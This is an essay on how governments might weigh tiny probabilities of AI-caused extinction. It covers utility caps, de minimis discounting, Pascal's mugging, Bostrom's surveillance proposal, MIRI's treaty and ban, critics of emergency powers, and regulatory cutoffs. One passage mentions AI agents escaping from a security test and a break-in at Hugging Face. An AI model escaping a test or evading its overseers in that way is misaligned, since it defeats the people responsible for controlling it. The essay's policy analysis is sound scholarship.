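The continuity rule requires a ceiling, but any finite value of *k* satisfies it. Regulators cannot infer the right value from people's everyday choices either. Wages for dangerous jobs show how people value small risks, and for losses on that scale the score is nearly proportional to the number of deaths whether *k* is 10 billion or 1 trillion. Weitzman found the same difficulty in climate models. Jones can calculate a ceiling from the value of a statistical life only after choosing γ, and that ceiling applies to the benefits of consumption.

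An official could instead ask citizens about very large disasters, for example what chance of losing all eight billion people would be as bad as losing one billion for certain. Someone who counts every death equally would answer 12.5%, and a *k* of 10 billion implies about 17%. But people who think extinction is uniquely bad would give an answer below 12.5%, and the formula cannot represent their view with any value of *k*.

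An official who counts only people now alive doesn't need the curve, because the total is already limited to eight billion deaths. Every death can then count equally, which avoids the conflict with individual interests in the choice between the disaster and the gamble.

An official who does count future people must defend *k* as a judgment about how much a government should sacrifice. A *k* of 10 billion means that lowering the probability of any catastrophe by one in a million never justifies more than about 10,000 certain deaths. Citizens can understand and dispute that statement much more easily than an exponential formula. They would also have more reason to trust it if the government had published it before the warning and applied it equally to pandemics and asteroids.

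Some decisions don't require an exact value of *k*. An official could approve audits that lower the probability of extinction by one in 100,000, because they would be worth at least 10,000 lives at every value in the table, or $100 billion at $10 million per life. A training halt that lowered the probability by only one in a billion and caused 10,000 deaths by delaying new medicines would not be justified at any of the three ceilings. Without a ceiling, it would be justified, because with 10¹⁶ future lives at stake it would save an expected 10 million, a thousand times the number of deaths.

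## Ignoring small probabilities: discounting and de minimis thresholds

A government that does not want to cap the size of a loss can instead ignore very small probabilities or round them to zero. Philosophers call this probability discounting. Tarsney traces the idea back at least to a 1714 letter by the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli. Risk analysts speak of a de minimis threshold, a level below which a decision-maker may ignore a risk. The name comes from a legal maxim that the law does not concern itself with trifles.

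Most people ignore small risks every day. A cook who is missing an ingredient may wonder whether the shops are still open, but probably not whether the drive there will kill someone. Smith (2022), in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, argues that ignoring such risks can be necessary as well as convenient. Many people would let any number of strangers suffer a mild headache rather than kill one innocent person. If every headache counts equally, this preference implies that a death is infinitely bad, and so is any chance of a death. People with this preference could never drive to the pharmacy to get painkillers for a friend unless they ignored the tiny chance of a fatal accident.

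### Four ways to ignore a small probability

Suppose a government ignores probabilities below one in a million. It can pay for a hospital program that saves 100 lives, or for a safety program that lowers the probability of human extinction by one in ten million. With eight billion lives at stake, the safety program saves 800 lives in expectation, so a government that maximized expected value would choose it. If there were ten million equally likely futures, the safety program would prevent extinction in exactly one of them.

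The result depends on the baseline risk. If the danger is remote, extinction happens in only one of 10 million possible futures, and the safety program removes that risk. If the baseline risk is 5%, extinction happens in 500,000 of those futures without the program and in 499,999 with it.

*State discounting* means ignoring improbable states of the world, where a state is a set of facts outside the government's control. The safety program makes a difference in only one state, which has a probability of one in ten million. A government that ignores this state sees no benefit in the program at either baseline, so it funds the hospital.

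Under *outcome discounting*, the government lists the possible results of each option, crosses out any whose probability is below the threshold, and scales up the remaining probabilities until they add up to one. If the danger is remote, it crosses out extinction and funds the hospital. If the baseline risk is 5%, extinction stays on both lists, so the government compares 5% with 4.99999% in the usual way and funds the safety program.

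*Tail discounting* means ignoring the best and worst outcomes of each option. The government lines up the ten million futures from worst to best and drops the ten at each end. If the danger is remote, only one future ends in extinction, and it is dropped with the ten worst. If the baseline risk is 5%, 499,990 extinctions remain without the safety program and 499,989 with it. The difference is still one future, so the government funds the program.

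*Quantile discounting* ranks each option's possible futures from worst to best, compares the options position by position, and ignores differences that occur at only a tiny share of positions. With 10 million equally likely futures for each option and a 5% baseline risk of extinction, the 500,000th position is an extinction if the government funds the hospital and a surviving world if it funds the safety program. At each of the 9.5 million positions after that, the hospital does better by 100 lives. The government ignores the one position where the safety program does better, because it is less than a millionth of the total, and funds the hospital.

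| Version | What the government ignores | Choice if the baseline risk is one in ten million | Choice if the baseline risk is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| State discounting | Improbable states of the world | Hospital | Hospital |
| Outcome discounting | Improbable results | Hospital | Safety program |
| Tail discounting | The best and worst extremes of each option | Hospital | Safety program |
| Quantile discounting | Small differences between options | Hospital | Hospital |

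### Splitting one risk into many

State and outcome discounting depend on how finely the government divides the possibilities. Pruss (2022) imagines a game that pays a random whole number of dollars, from a loss of $1 to some very large prize. If the top prize is $2 million, the game pays about $1 million on average, and anyone should want to play. But each result has a probability of about one in two million, so a player who ignores every result less likely than one in a million has none left to consider.

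The same thing can happen to a warning about AI. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a disaster, and its death toll is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 8,000,000,000. The chance of any exact toll is about one in 800 billion. An official who listed each toll separately and ignored probabilities that small would ignore the whole disaster.

Analysts can also end up ignoring a large risk if they divide it by cause and apply the threshold to each part. Suppose automated AI research could lead to extinction in a thousand different ways, each with a probability of 9 in 10 million. Each is below the threshold of one in a million, but together they have a probability of about 9 in 10,000, which is an expected loss of about seven million lives. A company could therefore avoid regulation by dividing its risks finely enough that each falls below the threshold.

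One solution is to limit the total probability that a government may ignore. It could ignore the least likely outcomes until their combined probability reached one in a million, which would leave nearly all of the thousand paths in consideration. But the outcomes in Pruss's game are all equally likely, so this rule doesn't determine which to ignore first. Tail discounting does, because it ranks outcomes from worst to best and starts at the two ends. It also makes the labels given to different paths to extinction irrelevant, because all extinctions are grouped at the bad end of the ranking, whatever caused them.

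Splitting is harder to prevent when separate decisions create the risks. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, argue that a sensible threshold must depend on how many people face the risk. A lifetime risk of one in a trillion seems negligible, but in a world of 10²⁰ people it would kill about 100 million of them. Suppose many local authorities separately decide whether to allow the same chemical. Each finds that the danger to its own residents is below the threshold and disregards it, although the chemical is almost certain to kill someone somewhere in the country.

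If a national regulator decided for everyone at once, it would also have to consider later generations and every other chemical it expected to approve. No regulator can foresee all that. One of the main practical reasons for having a threshold is to make decisions easier, and a threshold that required such foresight would not do that.

### Where the threshold could come from

Lundgren and Stefánsson also discuss several ways to justify a threshold, most of which the philosopher Martin Peterson had already criticized. One proposal is to ignore a man-made risk if it is no greater than the natural risk of the same kind. But natural risks, such as radon gas, can be serious, and AI acceleration has no natural counterpart to compare it with.

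Another proposal is to ignore a risk if nobody could establish afterward whether it had done any harm. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson objected with an example of three substances that each raise the risk of death by half a percentage point. If 1,000 people are exposed to each, the first raises the number of deaths from zero to five, and doctors can identify the victims. The second raises it from 10 to 15, so statisticians can detect the increase but cannot tell who died because of it. The third raises it from 100 to 105, which looks like random variation. The proposal would count only the third as harmless, although each kills five people. The effect of a law that lowered a 5% risk of extinction by one in 100,000 would be even harder to detect, because there would be only one outcome to observe.

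A government that chose a threshold would have to explain why it ignores a risk of 1 in a million but not one of 1.00001 in a million. Peterson replies, much as Barrett does, that the boundary is vague. Vagueness would explain why experts disagree about the right threshold, but wherever the boundary lies, a risk above it can still be split into smaller risks that fall below it.

### Options that are plainly worse

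In Lundgren and Stefánsson's best-known example, two paints for a playground are identical except that one contains a chemical that could cause cancer in children with a very rare condition. The chance that such a child will ever visit the playground is below the threshold. A risk analyst who ignores that chance must rank the paints as equal, even though the paint without the chemical is better if such a child visits and just as good otherwise.

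Using the ignored possibilities to break ties would lead the analyst to choose the safer paint, but *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities* points out that this isn't enough to save outcome discounting. Suppose an emergency plan has a 1.5 in a million chance of saving exactly one million lives. A rival plan would work in the same emergencies and always save slightly more people. It would save 1,000,001 by day and 1,000,002 by night, each with a probability of 0.75 in a million. Both of the rival plan's good results fall below the threshold of one in a million, while the original plan's single result stays above it. A government that ignored results below the threshold would choose the worse plan, and the tie-breaking rule wouldn't apply because the plans wouldn't be tied.

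Tail discounting with a tie-breaker avoids this mistake, but it permits money pumps, which are series of trades that leave someone worse off for certain. Kosonen considers them a difficult challenge for anyone who wants to ignore small probabilities. Suppose an agency ignores the best and worst 1% of futures and faces a 50% chance of an outbreak next year. If it happens, an experimental drug would have a 1.5% chance of saving 10,000 lives, while ordinary care would certainly save 20. The agency already has a contract for the drug.

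Before anyone knows whether there will be an outbreak, the drug has only a 0.75% chance of saving anybody. The agency ignores that chance and pays a small fee to switch to ordinary care. If an outbreak occurs, the drug's chance rises to 1.5%. Even after the agency ignores the best 1% of futures, about half a percentage point remains, which is worth about 50 lives, so the agency pays another fee to switch back. It has then paid two fees to return to the contract it had at the start. If there is no outbreak, it has paid one fee and gained nothing.

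An agency that foresaw the problem might pay someone to make its switch to ordinary care irreversible, even though it could keep ordinary care for free by not switching back. It could also decide in advance to stick to its plan, but it would then have to turn down an option it had come to prefer, like the fanatic who promises not to exchange a result.

### Practical use and weak evidence

Risk analysts commonly ignore small risks despite these objections. Aven and Seif (2022), in *On the foundation and use of the de minimis principle*, note that most of the debate is about risk understood as probability, and they also consider approaches that focus on uncertainty. The difference matters for AI because an official may guess a one-in-a-billion chance of failure for a system that nobody understands, while an engineer may calculate the same figure from long experience with a machine. A government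 could reasonably ignore the risk the engineer calculated and still investigate the one the official guessed.

Lundgren and Stefánsson accept that confidence can differ in this way. The chance of heads is one half both for a well-tested coin and for a coin known to have either two heads or two tails, but a cautious person might treat bets on the two coins differently. If a government set a stricter threshold for weaker evidence, the problems with splitting and with the paint would still arise at the threshold for each level of evidence.

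Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* argues that evidence is usually too coarse to support a definite probability for a very improbable outcome, and that this is sometimes a good reason to treat the probability as zero. It presents this as better than applying a fixed threshold to probabilities that are already known. An official cannot tell whether the probability that a stranger has magical powers is one in 10²⁰ or one in 10⁴⁰, and could reasonably round both to zero. The effect of an AI audit is different because the evidence, though too coarse to show that an audit would lower the risk by one in 100,000, is also too coarse to rule out a reduction of one in 1,000.

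### Smith's test of abnormality

Smith proposes that people may ignore possibilities that are abnormal, rather than those that are merely improbable. A possibility is abnormal if it would need a special explanation if it happened. If a bus ride that normally takes 20 minutes takes an hour, there must be some reason, such as a breakdown. A particular ticket winning the lottery is improbable but not abnormal, because nobody needs to explain why that ticket came up. Smith would let people either ignore sufficiently abnormal possibilities and weigh the rest by their probabilities, or consider everything.

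This solves the problem in Pruss's game, where every result is equally normal. It also removes the inconsistency that splitting creates, because a group of possibilities is as normal as its most normal member. An official would treat the thousand paths to extinction the same way whether they were listed separately or presented as a single risk. But if each path needed a special explanation, the official could ignore all of them, even if their combined probability was substantial.

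In *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*, Smith answers three objections from Lundgren and Stefánsson. They point out that someone who ignores abnormal possibilities would still rank the two paints as equal. Smith replies that the equal ranking may be acceptable if the danger is one that people may ignore, or that expected utility can break the tie.

Lundgren and Stefánsson also object that many diseases are abnormal but cheap to treat, and that some, such as early Lyme disease, may have no symptoms. Smith replies that abnormality depends on the evidence. A traveler with no symptoms and no known tick bite may book a trip without considering Lyme disease. If the traveler finds a bite, Lyme disease would need less explanation, and ignoring it may no longer be justified.

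Their last objection is that the most extreme dangers can also be the most abnormal, such as very high levels of radon in a building. Smith answers that knowing the average is low doesn't make a high level abnormal, though it might be abnormal in a building that had passed thorough tests. But Smith accepts that people may sometimes ignore the risk of even the worst disasters. For example, a shopper who drives past diplomatic buildings might hit an envoy's car, stop the envoy from reaching urgent peace talks and so cause a nuclear war. Smith thinks the shopper should still be free to choose a shop by its prices and distance.

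An advantage of this test for AI warnings is that new evidence can change the result. Before 2026, an official might have thought that a large group of AI agents escaping from a security test would need a great deal of explanation. After the break-in at Hugging Face, another escape would need much less, although human extinction would still need more. But nobody has a way to measure how much explanation an event needs. A company could argue that any disaster would be abnormal because its system had passed every test, and officials would have no agreed way to decide whether those tests were good enough.

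### When the baseline risk is above the threshold

Tail discounting withstands the objections about splitting and inferior options better than state or outcome discounting does. But it cannot limit the weight of a tiny risk reduction if the baseline risk is already above the threshold. The audits described earlier lowered the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 4.999%. If a government ignores the worst one in a million futures, these figures become about 4.9999% and 4.9989%, and the difference is still one in 100,000. Tarsney likewise argues that when the risk of extinction is 50%, someone who uses tail discounting should sacrifice as much for a minute reduction as someone who maximizes expected value.

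Raising the threshold would help only if it exceeded the baseline risk. Even the median superforecaster's 0.38% is 3,800 times one in a million. To exclude a risk of that size, a government would have to ignore the worst 0.38% of futures, along with any other equally bad disaster that had a one in 300 chance. Kosonen, in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, likewise argues that ignoring small probabilities does not undermine the case for prioritizing the far future.

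Tail discounting can even fail to rule out giving in to a mugger's far-fetched threat. Smith imagines a stranger who threatens to start a nuclear war unless he gets someone's wallet. If there is a one-in-a-billion chance that he can do it, and the war would kill several billion people, refusing would cause several deaths in expectation. Someone who uses tail discounting cannot dismiss the threat, because the chance of nuclear war from other causes is already far above one in a million. The same problem arises if the stranger threatens any other disaster that people already have good reason to fear.

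Quantile discounting limits the weight of such small changes, whatever the baseline risk. State discounting can do so only if the government treats the future in which the measure makes a difference as a separate state. However, preferences under quantile discounting can form a cycle, as they did for the ministry that approved a million reasonable projects and killed two billion people.

Quantile discounting also brings back the splitting problem, as the earlier case of an AI law with a hundred clauses shows. Suppose each clause causes 100 deaths and lowers the risk of extinction by 9 in 10 million. A government with a threshold of one in a million would reject every clause if it voted on them separately. As a single law, they would cause 10,000 deaths and save 720,000 lives in expectation, and the combined reduction in risk would be far above the threshold.

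### Uncertainty about everything else

The choice between the hospital and the safety program has so far left out uncertainty about lives that the choice cannot affect, which Wilkinson's argument relied on. Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, compares this background of unaffected lives to the other assets of someone choosing a retirement fund. The saver cares about total wealth at 65, which depends on the fund and the value of everything else the saver owns.

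Tarsney proves that if this background uncertainty is large enough, the option with the higher expected value will stochastically dominate the other, as the gamble did in Wilkinson's argument. But more uncertainty is needed when the advantage depends on a smaller probability of a more extreme result. In *Small Probabilities and High Stakes* (2026), Tarsney gives the approximate threshold mentioned earlier. If one option has a sure benefit of *x* lives and the other has a probability *p* of an enormous benefit, the long shot dominates when

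*p* > *x*/*s*.

Here *s* is the spread of the background uncertainty, measured as the distance between its 25th and 75th percentiles.

If *s* is ten billion lives, the threshold for the hospital's 100 lives is one in 100 million. The safety program's chance of preventing extinction is ten times that. If preventing extinction would also make 10¹⁶ future lives possible, the safety program stochastically dominates the hospital. Any rule that respects stochastic dominance, including tail discounting with a suitable tie-breaker, then requires the government to fund the safety program. Quantile discounting no longer favors the hospital either, because with the background included, the safety program is at least as good at every position in the line.

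This result depends on several assumptions. The value of the world must be the sum of the value of all human and animal lives, in every place and time. A government that answers only to its own citizens can reject this assumption. The background must not depend on the government's choice or its outcome. Extremely bad totals must remain fairly likely. If their probability fell as fast as in a bell curve, the hospital would give a better chance of avoiding the very worst totals, and neither option would dominate. Finally, the possible benefit must be much larger than *s*, so the formula does not apply if only the eight billion people now alive are at stake.

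The result also depends on how likely preventing extinction is to lead to a vast future. If that chance is only one in 100, the safety program has a one-in-a-billion chance of producing the enormous benefit. That is a tenth of the threshold, so the government may choose the hospital. Tarsney thinks a chance below one in 100 would be too pessimistic. He also thinks the spread is probably much larger than human lives alone would suggest, because there have been so many animals. If *s* is a trillion lives, the threshold falls to one in ten billion, and the safety program dominates again. The choice can therefore depend on how much the lives of past animals mattered.

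There is always a tiny chance that a healthy commuter is carrying an unknown disease that could end humanity. With enough future lives at stake, a commuter who maximized expected value might have to wear full protective equipment to work every day. Tarsney argues that stochastic dominance is unlikely to require this, because the reduction in risk is too small compared with the sacrifice.

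## Whether any claimed catastrophe could justify any intrusion

Critics of AI restrictions worry that if a government acts on warnings of extinction, anyone could justify any measure to it by describing a bad enough disaster. Suppose an official always chooses the option with the highest expected value, and someone wants the government to jail every AI researcher. The official considers the jailing as bad as a million deaths and sees only a one-in-a-trillion chance that it would prevent a catastrophe. The person then has to claim that the catastrophe would kill more than 10¹⁸ people. If the official thought the chance was smaller, or if the measure was harsher, the person could claim more deaths.

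This argument relies on five assumptions, and people who want to avoid its conclusion have to reject at least one of them.

| Assumption | How to reject it |
|---|---|
| A catastrophe can be as bad as anyone cares to claim | Cap utility, or count only people now alive at a fixed price per life |
| Every claim has some chance of being true, and that chance always counts | Ignore tiny probabilities or far-fetched possibilities |
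| A claim does not lose credibility as fast as it grows | Shrink large claims toward what past cases suggest |
| The measure would prevent more catastrophe than it causes | Point to disasters that the measure itself could bring about |
| A large enough expected benefit justifies any measure | Forbid some measures whatever their benefits, as constitutions do |

### A pint of beer and the future of humanity

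A mugger can exploit these assumptions without magic or invented numbers. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Balfour imagines a stranger in a pub who tells a descendant of Pascal that a secret organization is preparing a plague that will kill everyone. The stranger says that the brewery that makes the pub's beer also develops vaccines, but is £2 short on its electricity bill. If Pascal's descendant buys the stranger a pint, the brewery can finish its vaccine in time.

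Pascal puts the chance that the plague is real at one in a billion, and the chance that the pint would then make the difference at one in a million. The combined chance is one in 10¹⁵, so with 10¹⁶ future lives at stake, the pint saves ten lives in expectation. Pascal objects that humanity has a 99% chance of dying out later from some other cause. That reduces the expected benefit to a tenth of a life, which is still worth much more than £2, so he buys the pint.

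Pascal should probably buy the pint even if he counts only the eight billion people now alive. The pint then saves an expected eight millionths of a life, worth $80 at $10 million per life. But $80 is the most he would pay in response to any story with those probabilities. If he counts all 10¹⁶ future lives, the original ten expected lives are worth $100 million, and the stranger could ask for much more than a pint. Balfour's mugger warns Pascal that maximizing expected utility might one day require him to commit murder.

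Kaczmarek, in *Waging War on Pascal’s Mugger*, would let people ignore some claims. He compares two offers that each cost pocket change and are very unlikely to do any good. In one, a shifty man promises to use magic to save a quadrillion people in another dimension. In the other, a warlord who is withholding medicine from millions of children promises to release it if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in a week's time. Kaczmarek would accept the warlord's offer and refuse the shifty man's, because snow in Los Angeles would be a surprise, but magic would force people to throw out their understanding of how the world works.

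Kaczmarek calls a possibility outlandish if it could happen only under theories that a person hardly believes. One person can do only so much, so a mugger who keeps raising the reward must eventually promise something outlandish, and bigger lies then stop working. Ignoring outlandish possibilities doesn't clearly protect Pascal in the pub, however, because plagues, vaccine laboratories and unpaid bills all exist. Officials can't easily dismiss AI warnings as outlandish either, because many researchers who study AI think extinction is a realistic possibility.

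### Bostrom's freedom tags

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), shows how a serious argument about technology can lead to extreme measures. He points out that it was only luck that nuclear weapons require materials that are hard to produce. If anyone could have made a bomb from glass, metal and a battery, some people would have used it to destroy cities. He hypothesizes that continued technological progress will at some point make such devastation extremely likely unless governments become much better at policing individuals and cooperating with each other.

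Sufficient policing might require everyone to wear a "freedom tag", a device around the neck with cameras and microphones. Software would monitor the recordings and pass anything suspicious to an officer, who could send the police or a drone. Bostrom estimates that the system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world GDP. Governments without such a system might jail anyone who seemed more than 1% likely to try to destroy a city, even if the indicators were unreliable. Bostrom thinks that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would probably support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

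The 1% threshold would fall as the stakes grew. In a city of a million people, a 1% chance of destruction means 10,000 expected deaths. If the weapon could kill all eight billion people, a suspect with a one-in-800,000 chance of using it would pose the same expected loss. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon, so a random stranger would be close to the threshold. With 10¹⁶ future lives at stake, the threshold would be one in a trillion, and the police would have to jail everybody. Bostrom doesn't propose this, but an official who maximized expected value with no limit on the stakes would have trouble avoiding it.

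Bostrom argues that the possibility of a dangerous invention is a reason for surveillance, and that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that his hypothesis is true. He explicitly gives no overall verdict on surveillance, and he warns of "turnkey totalitarianism", in which a government builds a surveillance system for emergencies and a later government uses it against its citizens.

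Governments could not dismiss Bostrom's argument by ignoring tiny probabilities, because he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that the vulnerable world hypothesis is false. The argument is harder to limit because, as he points out, a surveillance system would take years to build, but a dangerous discovery might leave only days or hours to respond. Governments might therefore have to build the system before they had evidence of any particular danger, when they would find it hardest to tell a sound warning from a false one.

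### A ban backed by force

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, also reach drastic conclusions without relying on tiny probabilities. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would cause human extinction. On the book's website, *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?* calls for a worldwide ban that governments would enforce with military action if necessary, even war. It concedes that a reckless government might accept a 5% chance of killing everyone for a 95% chance of great power, but describes building superintelligence as suicide. A review in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, objects that the book's central thesis is unproven.

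In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues draft a treaty that they think even a 10% chance of extinction should be enough to justify. Their treaty would prohibit training runs that use more than 10²⁴ computing operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 needed. Nobody could keep more than 16 advanced AI chips, worth about $500,000, outside a monitored facility. Governments would also ban some AI research and check on the people able to do it, perhaps for decades.

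Scher and colleagues include the research ban because better algorithms would otherwise undermine the limits on chips. The computing needed to reach a given capability has been falling by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a limit of 16 chips would have to drop to one chip within two and a half years to give the same protection. Eventually governments would have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable whether or not it would work. So they recognize a limit to acceptable intrusion but don't derive it from the size of the catastrophe.

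Most safety measures do some good even when they are incomplete. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, however, Yudkowsky argues that stopping 5% of AI research would only delay everyone's death slightly, not save 5% of humanity. If only a complete ban works, governments must be willing to enforce it everywhere. If diplomacy failed, he would have them destroy an unmonitored data center with conventional weapons, even in nuclear-armed North Korea. Someone who thinks partial measures would reduce the risk has much less reason to escalate this far.

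Yudkowsky opposes violence by individuals because other companies would replace any that an attacker stopped, and attacks would lose the movement public support. He compares such violence to killing puppies to cure a child's cancer, which doesn't work however certain the diagnosis is. His argument is a good answer to the charge that anyone who fears extinction must support terrorism. But it depends on facts about the AI industry, so it doesn't set a general limit on harsh measures that might work. If the stakes are unlimited, even a tiny chance of success would justify violence unless it were more likely to make things worse than to help. Yudkowsky's best reason to think it would be is the loss of public support.

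He also objects that some opponents treat the danger as unreal because people could use it to justify violence. He is clearly right about this. The blank-check argument may show that a government should not simply maximize expected value, but it isn't evidence that AI is safe.

### Objections to emergency powers

In the fall of 2026, several writers on the right and the left attacked the extinction warnings. Lind (2026), in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, argues that governments can deal with AI through existing laws, with some modifications. He thinks industry self-regulation and a comprehensive new law would both wrongly treat AI as one thing, when it is a tool with different uses in medicine, commerce and defense. He cites Donald Trump and Lina Khan, who led the Federal Trade Commission under Joe Biden, as unlikely allies on this point, though Khan also left room for new rules.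 Existing law may work well for products that companies sell. But Khan's examples concern dangerous products that companies create and release, and a company might use a system for its own research without releasing it.

Others suspect that the warnings are meant to frighten people. Strom (2026), in *Just Because the AI Doomerism Is Overhyped*, compares them to the "COVID playbook" and argues that terrified people will accept things they would normally refuse. Dragu (2026), in *Is the AI Doomer Wave a Genuine Alarm*, asks whether they are an excuse for global control. Greenfield (2026), in *AI and the Anti-AI Movement are Threats*, points to the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, which wants a global organization with exclusive control over all potentially dangerous AI research. The process that created this organization could later extend to other global problems, including climate change.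 If a government gave up power because of one feared catastrophe, the new body might therefore gain authority over other problems too.

From the left, Lennard (2026) argues in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that framing AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption diverts attention from data centers and AI weapons while executives get rich. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, calls extinction a story that the AI industry has imposed.

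*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) finds a similar problem on several sides of the debate. It compares texts from people who expect catastrophe (MIRI), people who want faster progress (the technology investor Marc Andreessen) and critics of present harms (the Distributed AI Research Institute). It concludes that all three groups tend to treat the course of AI as predetermined, which narrows the policies they consider. Because it examines only one text from each group, the study offers little evidence of how often governments follow such stories.

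### Who gains from a warning or a denial

If a government responds to the size of a claimed disaster, people have a reason to exaggerate. Suppose an agency gives every unverified warning a one-in-a-million chance of being true and acts if it expects more than 100 deaths. It would ignore an engineer who reports a fault that could kill 10,000 people, because the expected toll is 0.01 deaths, but order a shutdown if a competitor claims the same fault could kill eight billion, because the expected toll is then 8,000. Others would soon learn to claim extinction too, and the agency might then stop listening to honest warnings. Discounting large claims more heavily than small ones reduces the reward for exaggeration.

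AI companies have reasons both to exaggerate the danger and to play it down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of a civilization-scale disaster at 10–25%, according to Scher and colleagues. A warning like this advertises the power of the company's products, and strict rules might hurt smaller rivals more. Strom thinks the leading companies want a cartel that is too big to fail. But warnings can be expensive for the companies, as the fall in AI stocks in September showed. The companies also control much of the evidence. Because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found informative, outsiders cannot tell whether the company is overstating or understating the danger.

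Campaign groups don't sell AI, but they need the public to take the danger seriously. Miotti, who argues for a ban in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026), heads the campaign group ControlAI, which would have little reason to exist if superintelligence were harmless. Academic scientists such as Hinton and Bengio probably have less to gain, although their warnings bring them attention.

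People who deny the risk have interests too. Andreessen invests in technology companies, and a training ban would destroy much of the demand for Nvidia's chips. Yudkowsky argues that the founders of AI companies are unusually resistant to warnings, because anyone who could be talked out of their optimism would not be running such a company. Politicians want economic growth, and commentators can attract readers by exposing a supposed plot. Critics who focus on present harms compete for attention and funding with people who warn of extinction.

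A useful test of a statement is whether the speaker would make it even if it were false. Suppose a company has a 90% chance of warning of a danger if it is real and a 60% chance if it isn't. An official who put the chance of danger at 1% should raise it to about 1.5% after hearing the warning. Suppose an investor has a 90% chance of denying the danger if it isn't real and a 60% chance if it is. An official who hears only the denial should lower the estimate to about 0.7%. Hearing both should leave it at 1%, if the two statements are independent. Claiming a higher death toll wouldn't make the company's warning more credible. Measurements that others can check deserve more weight because they are harder to produce if the claim is false.

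### Guarding against the worst case

In the Lawfare article *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, Tokson (2024) argues that governments don't need precise probabilities to regulate AI. Tokson was replying to an essay in AI as Normal Technology by Narayanan and Kapoor, who hold that a state must justify restrictions with reasons people could accept. Tokson objects that this principle would invalidate a large share of existing law.

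Tokson recommends a rule called maximin for technologies with uncertain effects and a "nontrivial" risk of catastrophe. The rule is to choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Tokson thinks AI meets these conditions because most experts see at least a 10% chance of extinction or something equivalent. Scher and colleagues report a lower share, 38%, for one question in a 2023 survey of AI researchers, but that is still a substantial minority.

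Phillips-Robins objects that a rule of this kind has no stopping point. He imagines a drug that will probably save thousands of lives over ten years but has a 0.001% chance of a serious long-term defect that the trials missed. Millions of people would take it, so under maximin a regulator would have to reject it. Tokson could reply that such a small risk is trivial, but deciding which risks are trivial requires an estimate of their probability. An official who has that estimate might as well use cost-benefit analysis. Tokson himself argues that experts can estimate the risk of extinction by multiplying the probabilities of the steps leading to it. If they can, the main reason for looking only at the worst case is weaker.

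Maximin is also little help in choosing between measures. Tokson supported a fairly mild California bill that would have imposed basic safety requirements on developers of the most advanced models. Extinction would remain possible under that bill, an audit requirement or a training halt, so if the official looks only at the worst outcome, all three are equally bad. If the official instead chooses the measure that makes extinction least likely, he must choose it even if it is barely more effective than a mild one and costs vastly more.

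### Catastrophe on both sides

Phillips-Robins points out that either choice in a decision can lead to the worst case. Research on new pathogens might stop the next pandemic or cause it, and AI might cure terrible diseases or destroy humanity. Halting AI development could also lead to permanent tyranny, which would be an existential catastrophe. Bostrom warns that if a harmful ideology captured a world government, the regime might never allow the experiments that would reveal a better way to live. In a discussion of *enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, a critique of Bostrom's paper, one commenter notes that Bostrom would agree that surveillance and totalitarianism carry "astronomical risks".

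Both supporters and opponents of restrictions fear tyranny. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse the powers their treaty would give them, but they think racing ahead is more dangerous because perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence. Strom dismisses the extinction warnings as manipulation but also warns that AI could give governments totalitarian control over information.

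A halt could also let a rival win. In 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Even missing out on cures could be a vast loss if superintelligence would let people alive today live for many centuries.

When two catastrophes would be equally bad, the size of the stakes cannot determine whether to risk one to avoid the other. Suppose a training halt lowers the probability of extinction by one in 100,000 but raises the probability of permanent tyranny by one in 200,000, and either outcome would be as bad as losing 10¹⁶ lives. The halt then saves the equivalent of 50 billion lives in expectation. If it instead raises the probability of tyranny by one in 50,000, it loses the equivalent of 100 billion. Larger stakes would increase both figures without making either more likely to be correct.

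Balfour's Pascal hopes that opposite possibilities cancel out. Driving to one shop risks a collision with a peace envoy, an example Smith also discusses, but the bright orange packaging at the other shop might put a future leader who shops there in a rash mood. The mugger replies that the two stories need not be equally likely, and that even the smallest difference in probability can settle the choice. With 10¹⁶ lives at stake on each side, a difference of one in a billion amounts to ten million expected lives.

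Hardly anyone can judge differences that small. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* suggests that people can learn to reason about probabilities of one in 100 and perhaps one in 10,000, but mostly confuse themselves at one in a billion. An official therefore needs evidence that one catastrophe is substantially more likely than the other. This could include how quickly a rival could catch up during a halt, or how often governments have given up emergency powers. If the evidence favors neither, then as far as the official can tell, the two catastrophes cancel out. The lost research and delayed medicines are then a reason to reject the halt, however many lives each side claims are at stake.

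## How regulators and courts have defended cutoffs for remote risks

Regulators and judges have set cutoffs for remote dangers for decades, mostly without settling the philosophical objections to thresholds. Some chose a number below which they would disregard a risk. Others asked for evidence that the danger was real, or for proof that it was imminent. Opponents challenged many of these cutoffs in court, which forced officials to explain them.

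### One in a billion and one in a thousand

In 1978 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) lowered the legal limit for benzene, a chemical that causes leukemia, from 10 parts per million of workplace air to 1. OSHA had little evidence of how many workers this would save. It reasoned that nobody knew of a safe level for a carcinogen, so the limit should be as low as industry could manage. Industry groups sued, and in 1980 the Supreme Court struck the limit down by five votes to four in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute*.

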